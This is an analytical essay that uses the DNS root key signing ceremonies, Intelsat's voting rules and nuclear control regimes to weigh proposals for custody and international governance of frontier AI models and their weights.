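Verisign first creates the zone-signing keys for the coming quarter and sends ICANN a request containing their public halves. The signing computer has no network connection, so staff carry the request to it on a removable drive.

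The ceremony administrator can enter the safe room only with the internal witness. Two safe security controllers, one from each pair, then give access to the modules and the deposit boxes. At least three crypto officers unlock their boxes and check the seals and serial numbers on the bags inside. Staff start the computer from a copy of its operating system and set the clock by hand. IANA also publishes the operating system so that outsiders can examine it.

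Staff then activate the module by inserting three cards, one at a time. IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and prints it in a public document, so the protection depends entirely on who can get hold of the cards.

Before the module signs, ICANN must confirm that the request came from Verisign. It computes a hash of the request file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and checks the hash with Verisign over a separate channel, such as the telephone. The module then signs the keys for the coming quarter, which is divided into nine slots of about ten days each. Each signature lasts 21 days, so the signatures for neighbouring slots overlap. The officers must stay while the module is active.

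Anyone can watch the live stream, and IANA later adds footage from three audit cameras to the records it publishes. Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer, recorded that 19 people attended a ceremony in April 2023, which had a 44-page script and lasted three and a half hours. The volunteers never handle the signing key. ICANN staff do the signing while the volunteers watch, as the key-holder writing for APNIC points out.

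### The one-in-a-million estimate

Using the key normally takes at least seven people: the administrator, the witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. PTI estimates that if 5 percent of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to conspire is less than one in a million.

That calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. If each person has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that three or more of a site's seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The rest of the protection comes from needing dishonest people in the other roles at the same time.

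But the people in those other roles answer to ICANN. If its management decided to misuse the key, or a court ordered it to, all four could get the same instruction. The probabilities would no longer multiply, and only the three outsiders would remain as a safeguard. This matters for any AI version because supporters of split keys most want to prevent misuse by the custodian itself, and seven signatures from one company's employees may give little more protection against that than one.

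The crypto officers do look more independent. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 current officers under 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland, with only one from the United States. One of the seven recovery share holders is from China. No single government could easily pressure enough of them at home, though the crypto officers must all travel to the United States to use their keys.

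### What the volunteers can stop

Someone with a copy of the signing key could approve a false zone-signing key and use that to sign a false root zone. Resolvers that received the false zone would accept it as genuine. The ceremony makes this hard to do in secret. A thief inside ICANN would have to get past colleagues, cameras and access logs, and would probably leave a broken seal that a crypto officer could find at the next ceremony.

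The volunteers have no such influence over the contents of the genuine root zone, because they help approve Verisign's keys in advance and never see individual changes. PTI allows the key to sign only the set of keys at the top of the zone, or itself to prove possession.

A quorum that met once a quarter to unlock an AI model would face a similar problem. Its members could refuse to unlock the model, but once they agreed, they would have no say over how people used it until they next met.

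Refusing to take part is also a crude way to object to one decision, because it threatens every domain. To block an ordinary ceremony, five of a site's seven crypto officers would have to stay away, and ICANN could then move the ceremony to the other site, which has seven officers of its own. Blocking both sites would take at least ten people. Nothing would break at first, because ceremonies take place at least 33 days before anyone needs the new signatures. When the old signatures expired, resolvers that check them would start rejecting answers from the whole root zone, even if the officers had objected only to a decision about .org.

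Even a complete boycott might fail. IANA requires emergency procedures for when too few representatives can attend a ceremony. After declaring a disaster, PTI may depart from its normal controls without the volunteers' consent, provided its own management agrees and it documents and announces what it has done.

ICANN also chooses the volunteers. It invites statements of interest and excludes anyone directly affiliated with itself, PTI or Verisign. Filip volunteered in 2010, heard in 2018 that he was a candidate for backup representative, passed a background check and attended his first ceremony as a crypto officer in 2022. Officers and share holders are supposed to serve limited terms, but four of the current 21 have been in place since 2010. ICANN has an obvious interest in choosing competent and respected people, but much less in choosing people who might one day refuse to cooperate.

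The volunteers are therefore better able to report misuse of the key than to prevent it. IANA similarly says that it invites them in order to improve confidence in the system. If ICANN tried to misuse the key during a ceremony, several outside experts would be there to tell everyone else, which is a valuable safeguard but a much weaker one than a veto.

### A postponement, a jammed safe and a pandemic

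ICANN planned to change the key for the first time on 11 October 2017. Shortly before then, data suggested that some resolvers did not yet have the new key. Verisign, writing on CircleID (2017), welcomed ICANN's decision to wait. The data gave a lower bound on how much might break, and nothing about the old key made the change urgent.

ICANN (2018) described the signals as confusing, and spent months evaluating them before it proposed a new date. Its board approved the date in September 2018, and the change went ahead on 11 October. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), published four days later, reported minimal disruption and said that no problem had come close to the threshold for considering a return to the old key. ICANN and its board made both decisions, to wait and to go ahead, after consulting engineers and network operators, and holding a crypto officer's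 key gave nobody a vote in either.

The next problem came on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, when staff found that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the material inside was not at risk and that the ceremony could move to Culpeper if necessary. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff took turns guarding the room. The ceremony took place in El Segundo on 15 February, the first in ten years to be delayed.

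Two months later, the volunteers could not travel because of the pandemic. ICANN had signatures only until the end of June, and without another ceremony, validation would have started to fail in July (Domain Incite, 2020). In March Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions, emailed three options to a list of network operators: hold the ceremony as planned, hold it later with only American volunteers, or use the disaster procedure and hold it with staff alone. Davies was leaning towards the last. He wrote that ICANN had designed its sites with staff-only ceremonies in mind and could get the cards either by asking volunteers to send in their keys or by drilling open their boxes.

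Sergey Myasoedov replied on the list that using the credentials without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies said that the representatives, vendors and auditors he had consulted were broadly supportive.

ICANN's board approved the plan, and the ceremony went ahead in El Segundo on 23 April with seven people in the room. Four volunteers had each wrapped their deposit-box key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to a different staff member. The volunteers watched over a video stream and could speak up through a private chat. ICANN had the module sign nine months of keys instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year, and withheld the extra signatures until Verisign needed them.

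It worked, and the internet's users noticed nothing. But between the arrival of those bags and their return, ICANN's staff had everything they needed to use the key alone. The only safeguards were the seals, the cameras and the division of the keys among four employees. The volunteers had agreed to this, but the alternative on Davies's list was to use a drill. Myasoedov had a point. Once a custodian has shown that it can manage without the other key-holders, they can no longer be sure that their refusal would stop it.

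ICANN had good reason to bend its rule in 2020, because following it strictly would have cut off part of the internet over a travel ban. Any threshold scheme needs a plan for when too few holders can attend, and whoever controls that plan can act without the holders in an emergency. For the root, ICANN's management controls the plan, and in 2020 it had the board's approval. An AI scheme could give the emergency power to somebody else, such as a court or a second group of key-holders, though that would slow the response to a real emergency.

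The Register listed questions IANA was asking at the time, including whether it should open sites outside the United States, whether it needed a standby key, and whether the ceremonies served any purpose in their current form. In-person ceremonies resumed in 2022, and both sites are still in the United States. The key-holder who wrote for APNIC still worries that this would let one government keep out all the foreign volunteers, and suggests a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

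### The change of October 2026

ICANN had hoped to replace the key again in 2021, but the pandemic delayed the change, and staff generated a successor only in April 2023. They then had to abandon that key because the modules were reaching the end of their life, according to an ICANN timeline on NOG.fi, the site of a Finnish network operators' group. They generated another key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

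Changing the key also required the people who rely on it to be ready, so splitting access to it at ICANN's end did not make the change easier. ICANN published the new key in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key only after detecting it for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN counted more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status to be ready.

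The August 2026 ceremony produced signatures for the quarter in which the key would change. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists separate signing logs for changing the key, keeping the old one and going back to it after a change. If the change had gone badly, ICANN and Verisign could have returned to the old key without calling back the volunteer crypto officers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the officers had helped to authorise both the change and its reversal, and had left the two organisations to choose between them.

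Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages in the first days after the new key took over on 11 October, but it relayed an administrator's report that mail had piled up on servers running older versions of Ubuntu. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced missing pictures on Reddit to a year-old router. The router's latest official firmware, released that August, trusted only the old key, although the new one had been public for 21 months, so the router rejected correct DNS answers when signature checking was on.

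IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now sets out a three-year cycle in which each new key is public for about two years before it takes over. That gives ICANN something close to the standby key it was considering in 2020, since resolvers will already trust the new key if the current one has to be replaced early. The next change will be harder in one respect, because ICANN also plans to switch to a different type of signature. It expects to generate that key in 2027.

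If someone steals the key before a successor is ready, PTI aims to publish an interim one within 48 hours. Resolvers would have to adopt the interim key, but the stolen key would be useless once they stopped trusting it. A developer whose model weights leak has no similar way to make the leaked copies useless.

### Sixteen clean audits

Every year an accounting firm independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign audits the operation. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions. Few organisations could show a better record. Anyone can also watch footage of the operation.

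In ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023, the auditor examined management's assertion that its controls were well designed and had worked. The sixteen annual audits since 2010 include the one for 2020, when employees held the volunteers' keys. ICANN could pass that year because it had a disaster procedure and followed it. An auditor can confirm that staff followed the rules, but a clean report is not evidence that the volunteers could have stopped staff from using the exceptions.

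### The nuclear comparison

Proposals for AI that require more than one person to approve a dangerous act appear to draw more on the two-person rule for nuclear weapons than on the root's key ceremonies. Under that rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out certain steps without a second authorised person present. The rule is easier to explain than a ceremony with smart cards and deposit boxes, and it comes from a field where a mistake could kill millions.

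However, both people belong to the same armed forces and answer to the same commanders. The rule lets either of them stop a colleague who has lost his mind or changed sides, but it gives them no independent right to refuse a lawful order that reaches them both. Similarly, if an AI company made two of its engineers approve every access to a model's weights, a spy on the staff would find it harder to steal the model, but the chief executive could misuse it as easily as before.

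The root ceremonies add people who do not work for the custodian, live under different governments, and can describe in public what they saw. For anyone worried about the AI company itself, this is the part to copy, with two changes that ICANN has not made. Someone other than the custodian would choose the key-holders, and the custodian could not suspend the requirement for them on its own.

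## The case for custody by governments

Outside key-holders can restrain an AI company only if somebody appoints them and makes the company obey. Supporters of custody by governments think only states can do this. A model that could direct drones, break into a rival's networks or speed up weapons research would matter in war, and they don't expect any state to leave control of it to a private body. NTIA ruled out an intergovernmental successor in 2014, but the task it was handing over was clerical. ICANN has no police or army, and a defence ministry that wanted a powerful model would have no reason to wait for a similar body's approval.

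*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, takes the argument furthest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If such systems took over AI research and improved very quickly, the project that built them would have to decide whose instructions they followed, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. With a large enough lead, that board could disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival, which would effectively make it a world government. Forethought thinks this is likely enough to plan for, though it does not predict it.

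Forethought would rather see governments in that position than a company. Nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. The company's own government would probably step in first, hurriedly and without other countries. On this argument, governments will end up in control anyway, and the choice is whether they plan for it. Forethought wants several democracies to share power, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It holds these views weakly, and they depend heavily on progress being sudden. If AI improves gradually and several countries keep pace, no project's board will come close to ruling the world.

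Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, base their case on sovereignty instead, and it does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capability. By their figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A country without its own frontier models can rent American or Chinese ones, which the supplier may degrade or cut off, or it can hold back from using them and grow weaker. They want mid-sized countries to pool their chips, researchers and data and build frontier models together.

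### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that governments could develop AI together on the model of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The more usual models are the Manhattan Project, which made the atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat's technology was mainly commercial but also had strategic value, and Hadshar and MacAskill expect the same of AGI.

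In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. A report from Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites. But if the government did nothing, AT&T, which owned almost all international telephone service from the United States, would probably build a network that served mainly rich countries. The government wanted to reach poorer countries too, to keep them from turning communist. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, and told it to work with other nations.

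The United States chose to negotiate with only a few governments. It kept the United Nations out because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that developing countries would insist on one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Governments began signing an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, only two years after Comsat's creation.

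Its terms are in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British printing of the text. Each member paid a fixed quota of the estimated $200 million cost, and owned and voted in the same proportion. The quotas came from estimates of international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted as well, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent to begin with and at no less than 50.5 percent however many countries joined, because newcomers could take at most 17 percent between them. (A cut of 17 percent would take 60.1 down to 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.)

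The committee that ran Intelsat had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided routine matters. The United States had enough votes to carry these alone, provided that members with another 8.5 votes were present to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, held. These decisions therefore required the support of both the United States and some of the other members.

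If sixty days passed without agreement on the satellites, a budget, a contract or a launch, the margin fell to 8.5, the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay the Americans for two months but could not stop them if those three countries sided with the Americans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Americans had obtained this early control by promising to renegotiate. The interim agreement required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and aimed to have them in force a year later, but they didn't take effect until February 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979.

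That was three years late, compared with sixteen for the root zone. Intelsat's members had signed an agreement that obliged them to renegotiate, whereas the root zone's deadline of 2000 was only a statement of American intentions. But Intelsat's old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay suited the United States.

Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took business from Intelsat and forced its prices down. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to use satellite service to win over developing countries. Governments had shared control of Intelsat for 37 years. They gave up that control in 2001, when they no longer needed it, and Intelsat became a private company.

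### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, MacAskill used this history to plan an organisation that would build AGI, in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. He expects to be wrong about most of the details but wanted to give critics a specific plan to criticise.

The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

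The United States would provide 52 percent of the money and own 52 percent of the equity. The eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

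The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants a lead big enough for the project to slow down, or stop for a few months, when the work becomes dangerous.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require members to give up frontier training of their own. A member could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model only with the project's approval and under oversight. Non-members that respected the same limit and did not attack members would be considered in good standing, and would get access to some of the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other non-members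 from AI-related trade.

MacAskill includes safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and split the decryption key among the founders, using Shamir's method or something like it, so that at least two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could read the weights.

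He doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. But if the United States owned the half of the chips on its territory, its partners could no longer stop it from using them.

MacAskill thinks the Americans might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure their supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to start a rival project. He admits that such threats sound far-fetched today, but governments might make them if they believed that AGI was close and that they would be powerless without a share in it. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that progress will be less explosive and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

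### Counting the votes

With 52 votes out of 100, the United States would win every ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to build into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any of them, because everyone else has only 48 votes. To pass one, it would need nearly 15 more votes. The other founders have 15 between them, so in practice all of them would have to agree unless the United States won votes from outside the group.

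The keys follow a different rule. Any six founders could decrypt the weights, and there are eight founders besides the United States. Six allies could therefore lose a vote on releasing the model, decrypt it anyway and run it in the data centres on their own territory. That would break the treaty, but MacAskill split the weights because he feared that a member might break it. Requiring the American share for every decryption would prevent this, but it would also let the United States stop its partners from decrypting the model.

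The shares without votes cause a bigger problem. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, only 77 votes would remain. The United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. To keep it below that threshold, other countries would have to buy more than one of those 23 points. It is unclear from the proposal whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. If it does not, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, almost 78 percent, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points. The same percentages apply on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23 percent, unless unsold shares count.

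The founders' rule would still constrain the United States, which would need five others to agree. But the draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then end up deciding alone when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and how to amend the treaty.

| Act | What it needs | Could the US do it alone? | Could the US block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
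| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Yes | Yes |
| Major decision, main proposal | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No | Yes |
| Major decision, draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Yes, if companies hold nearly all of the 23 percent | Yes |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | No |

The omission is presumably a slip in a working draft, and one sentence would fix it. Even so, Intelsat's formula was more robust, because the 1964 agreement required votes beyond the largest member's own on important matters. No member could therefore decide such a matter alone, however the shares changed.

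MacAskill also borrows Intelsat's interim terms. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could count on having more bargaining power later. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to accept such terms if its dominance in AI is growing. After five years with AGI, it might not need its partners' money, researchers or chips. The allies' only leverage by then would be the kill switches and the split weights, and it is an open technical question whether anyone can run a model while its weights stay split.

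### Agencies modelled on nuclear control

Governments could also control AI without building it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would have to notify its own government before a large training run and submit a risk assessment. In time it might need that government's permission for the run, and later for the model's release. The international agency would set common standards, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and check that governments enforced the rules, at first by remote monitoring and eventually by sending inspectors into data centres.

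The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do about them (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Belfield proposes a more direct penalty for an AI equivalent of the agency. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that failed the AI agency's checks could not import the most advanced AI chips. Those chips go out of date so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. To stop smuggling, governments would give every advanced chip an identity number, record each change of owner and audit the records at random.

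Belfield's third proposal is a joint project like MacAskill's, but without voting. The United States would make the decisions, and its allies and the companies would have a right to be consulted and to leave. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the aircraft first. Belfield ranks this kind of project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and the risks of conflict and misuse, but puts it last for feasibility.

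Belfield acknowledges that the chip controls depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. If others can do the same, a country that fails its inspections will lose less by going without the newest chips.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University who also worked on the plan for mid-sized countries, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that many of their writers think it inappropriate to copy the IAEA or any other single institution. AI is software that spreads easily and changes fast, private companies build it, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. A leaked model also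 has no real nuclear equivalent, since a thief can copy model weights but not uranium. Belfield answers that training, at least, is a physical process that inspectors can monitor. Monitoring training helps much less once someone has copied the finished model.

Hatz still finds the nuclear comparison useful. It offers terms for thinking about deterrence and arms races, and many examples of what went wrong. It also shows that governments will consider drastic ideas after a shock. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. MacAskill has a similar reason for writing a treaty that nobody is about to sign, since leaders in a crisis tend to use whatever plan is ready.

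### Deadlock, spies and the countries left out

International bodies that need consensus tend to stall. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms exports, where Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the lists. MacAskill's plan avoids most of this problem by letting the United States win ordinary votes, while Belfield's has no votes at all and so avoids it entirely. Both plans speed up decisions by giving the United States more control, even though the allies were included to limit that control.

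Any four founders of MacAskill's project could still block a major decision. If they block the release of a model, it stays locked up and little harm follows. But the draft treaty also treats enforcement as a major decision, so four founders could block action against a member that is secretly training its own model, and the cheating would continue. Drawing on Intelsat's sixty-day rule, the treaty could lower the threshold for enforcement when a dispute drags on, and keep it high for releasing weights.

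More members also mean more people who might spy. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Belfield replies that several of the other spies were Americans and that the United States already trusts its closest allies with highly sensitive intelligence. He would also keep the project's data centres in the United States, under American security. MacAskill's plan rules that out because it needs half of them abroad to guard against an American takeover. An AI project also could not be as open as Intelsat, whose members all had free use of the inventions from its contracts. Forethought suggests full technical access for a few founders and less for everyone else. Keeping the allies out would not solve the problem. In a study that Hatz summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with the security of Los Alamos,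 the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

A harder complaint to answer is that nine countries would control a technology that affects everyone. MacAskill calls this unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only realistic alternative to control by one country. Forethought adds that going from a single ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by much less. This is a strange way to count, because it makes including roughly nine-tenths of humanity look like a minor gain.

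Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries likely to join, the figure was 31 percent. That is much lower, but still not very reassuring, since those countries would hold the votes.

China is the hardest case. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will never consider a plan fair if it locks in one nation's lead. MacAskill's plan does this through its allocation of shares. According to the same study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons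 from spreading.

Belfield expects China to fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because a surprise attack would be hard to plan in secret with so many governments and companies involved. That may be true, but it does not give China a reason to stop building its own models. MacAskill proposes offering countries outside the project a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. If the project became as powerful as Forethought fears, nobody outside it could enforce that promise, and countries that doubted it would have good reason to keep building their own models or try to steal the project's weights.

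## The case against any central custodian

Any country outside an international AI project could keep building its own models. Opponents of a central custodian think the same problem defeats any custodian, public or private. The root zone gave its holder power because the network needs everyone to use one list. AI has no equivalent, because people can copy a model, modify it, replace it with another or train a new one. To get the kind of control the United States had over the root, somebody would first have to create a chokepoint, and everybody else would then have to trust whoever held it.

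Chris McElroy wrote on CircleID that "AI has no root" and asked whether this made AI harder or easier to govern. Mark Datysgeld replied in the comments that the root was a kind of chokepoint unlikely to come again. Because everyone needs the same root, a narrow group could capture it. But anyone who dislikes the rules for a language model can copy an open model, retrain it and run it.

### What a refusal costs

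Suppose a thousand people use the ordinary root and ten use a rival. A shop that buys a name in the rival root can reach ten customers. Neither shops nor shoppers have a reason to switch until the other group does. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. McElroy, who helped create top-level domains in alternative roots, recalls that visitors had to change their computers' settings before a site in one of those domains would load.

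An AI model's value depends much less on how many others use it than a root zone's does. If a company uses a model to summarise customers' complaints, the summaries are equally good whether the company is the only user or one of a million. It may even prefer to be the only one, since a good model that competitors lack is an advantage. A rival model can therefore be very valuable on its first day.

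A custodian's power over someone it refuses is limited by how good their next best option is. An applicant that ICANN refuses a top-level domain has almost no alternative, but a company refused the best AI model can use the second best and lose only the difference in quality.

Models do lock in their users to some extent. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But DoorDash can start replacing the model without waiting for other companies to switch too.

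### Mueller's doubts about governing AI at all

Milton Mueller thinks well of the independent ICANN, but he doubts that AI is a separate thing that anyone could govern. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) treats "AI" as a loose label for new uses of computing, which depend on devices, networks, data and software. Governing it would mean controlling chip production, cloud companies, data and software more or less everywhere. Mueller thinks many current proposals are unworkable or would need "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on their supporters. In *It's just distributed computing*, he adds that primitive AI dates from the 1950s and that large-scale machine learning has raised the same public worries since the rise of the internet.

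His 2025 book leaves more room for institutions. According to Georgia Tech, it warns against assuming that state control is the best answer to fears about AI, because states often turn technologies into weapons or use them for surveillance. Mueller would rather explore multistakeholder arrangements, industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies. But he told Hendrix he did not know where a better balance between markets and regulation would come from. He did not expect it from individual states or agreements among them, and he did not think purely multistakeholder bodies could enforce hard rules. He was more certain that governments could not keep out an open model like China's DeepSeek, because "Anybody can copy it."

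Mueller's argument is strongest against attempts to regulate every use of AI. It is weaker against regulating frontier development, because only a few companies build the most capable models, in very large data centres, and a regulator can find them without controlling everyone's computers.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller also doubts the danger, and traces fears of artificial general intelligence to three related fallacies. Yet some of the danger has nothing to do with AGI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American model called Mythos Preview could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems and was too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026.

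### Several certifiers instead of one regulator

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, accepts that frontier AI needs rules but doesn't want one body to write them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers. Developers could choose to have a certifier check that they met a heightened standard of care. Those that met it would be protected from lawsuits for damages when customers misused their models. Developers that stayed out could still be sued as they can be now.

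Ball wants the certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because nobody yet knows which approach works. They would examine whole companies instead of single models, because developers change their models almost weekly. Many rules based on a model's size also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. He would concentrate on the frontier because it shows society what many more people will soon be able to do. By his estimate, anything that is expensive to do with AI today will cost about a tenth as much in a year. Ball thinks nobody can have total control of AI, so he aims for "a modicum of order".

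Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they rely on the government to approve and oversee certifiers. His system therefore still has a central authority, although approving a handful of certifiers is a much smaller power than approving every model.

Voluntary participation is a bigger weakness. Protection from American lawsuits matters most to companies that Americans can easily sue, so it gives a developer in Beijing very little reason to join. Ball also acknowledges that developers who publish a model's weights often cannot monitor how people use the model and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place.

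### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AI with companies but spread their ownership. Under the "open global investment" model he proposed in 2025, one or more companies would develop AGI under their home government's rules, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Even rival states could invest, perhaps with each country capped at 20 percent. Bostrom thinks powerful investors would then want to protect the companies' property rights instead of seizing the technology. He also thinks the plan is practical, because stock markets and company law already exist, while an international project would need a new treaty.

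Bostrom argues that ownership by shareholders around the world would be fairer than an AI project owned by the American state. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, which is slightly less unequal.

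That comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand, and the thousand-vote shares could go to chosen founders. One founder's share would then cancel out a thousand ordinary ones. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread too.

In one version of the plan, a single company takes the lead, and governments help it by hindering its competitors and letting it buy them. That company would be a central custodian with shareholders. The other version has several companies and looks much like today's industry. Bostrom does not choose between the two.

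Either way, foreign investors would have to trust the home government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A foreign shareholder could have lost the use of the models while keeping every share. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

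The order supports the fear of concentrated power, but it also weakens the claim that AI has nothing for a custodian to hold. Customers use a closed model through its developer's service, so the government needed to write to only one company.

### How far behind the open models are

An open-weight model has no such switch, because anyone can download its weights. Datysgeld pointed out that a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already run useful open-weight models, and that copies are stored on hard drives around the world. The closer these models are in capability to the best closed models, the more they undermine a custodian.

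In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones. In cyber skills, the best open model in October 2026 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The gap was about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. On an index that combines many tests, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

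A few months can make a large difference in ability. In July 2026 Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

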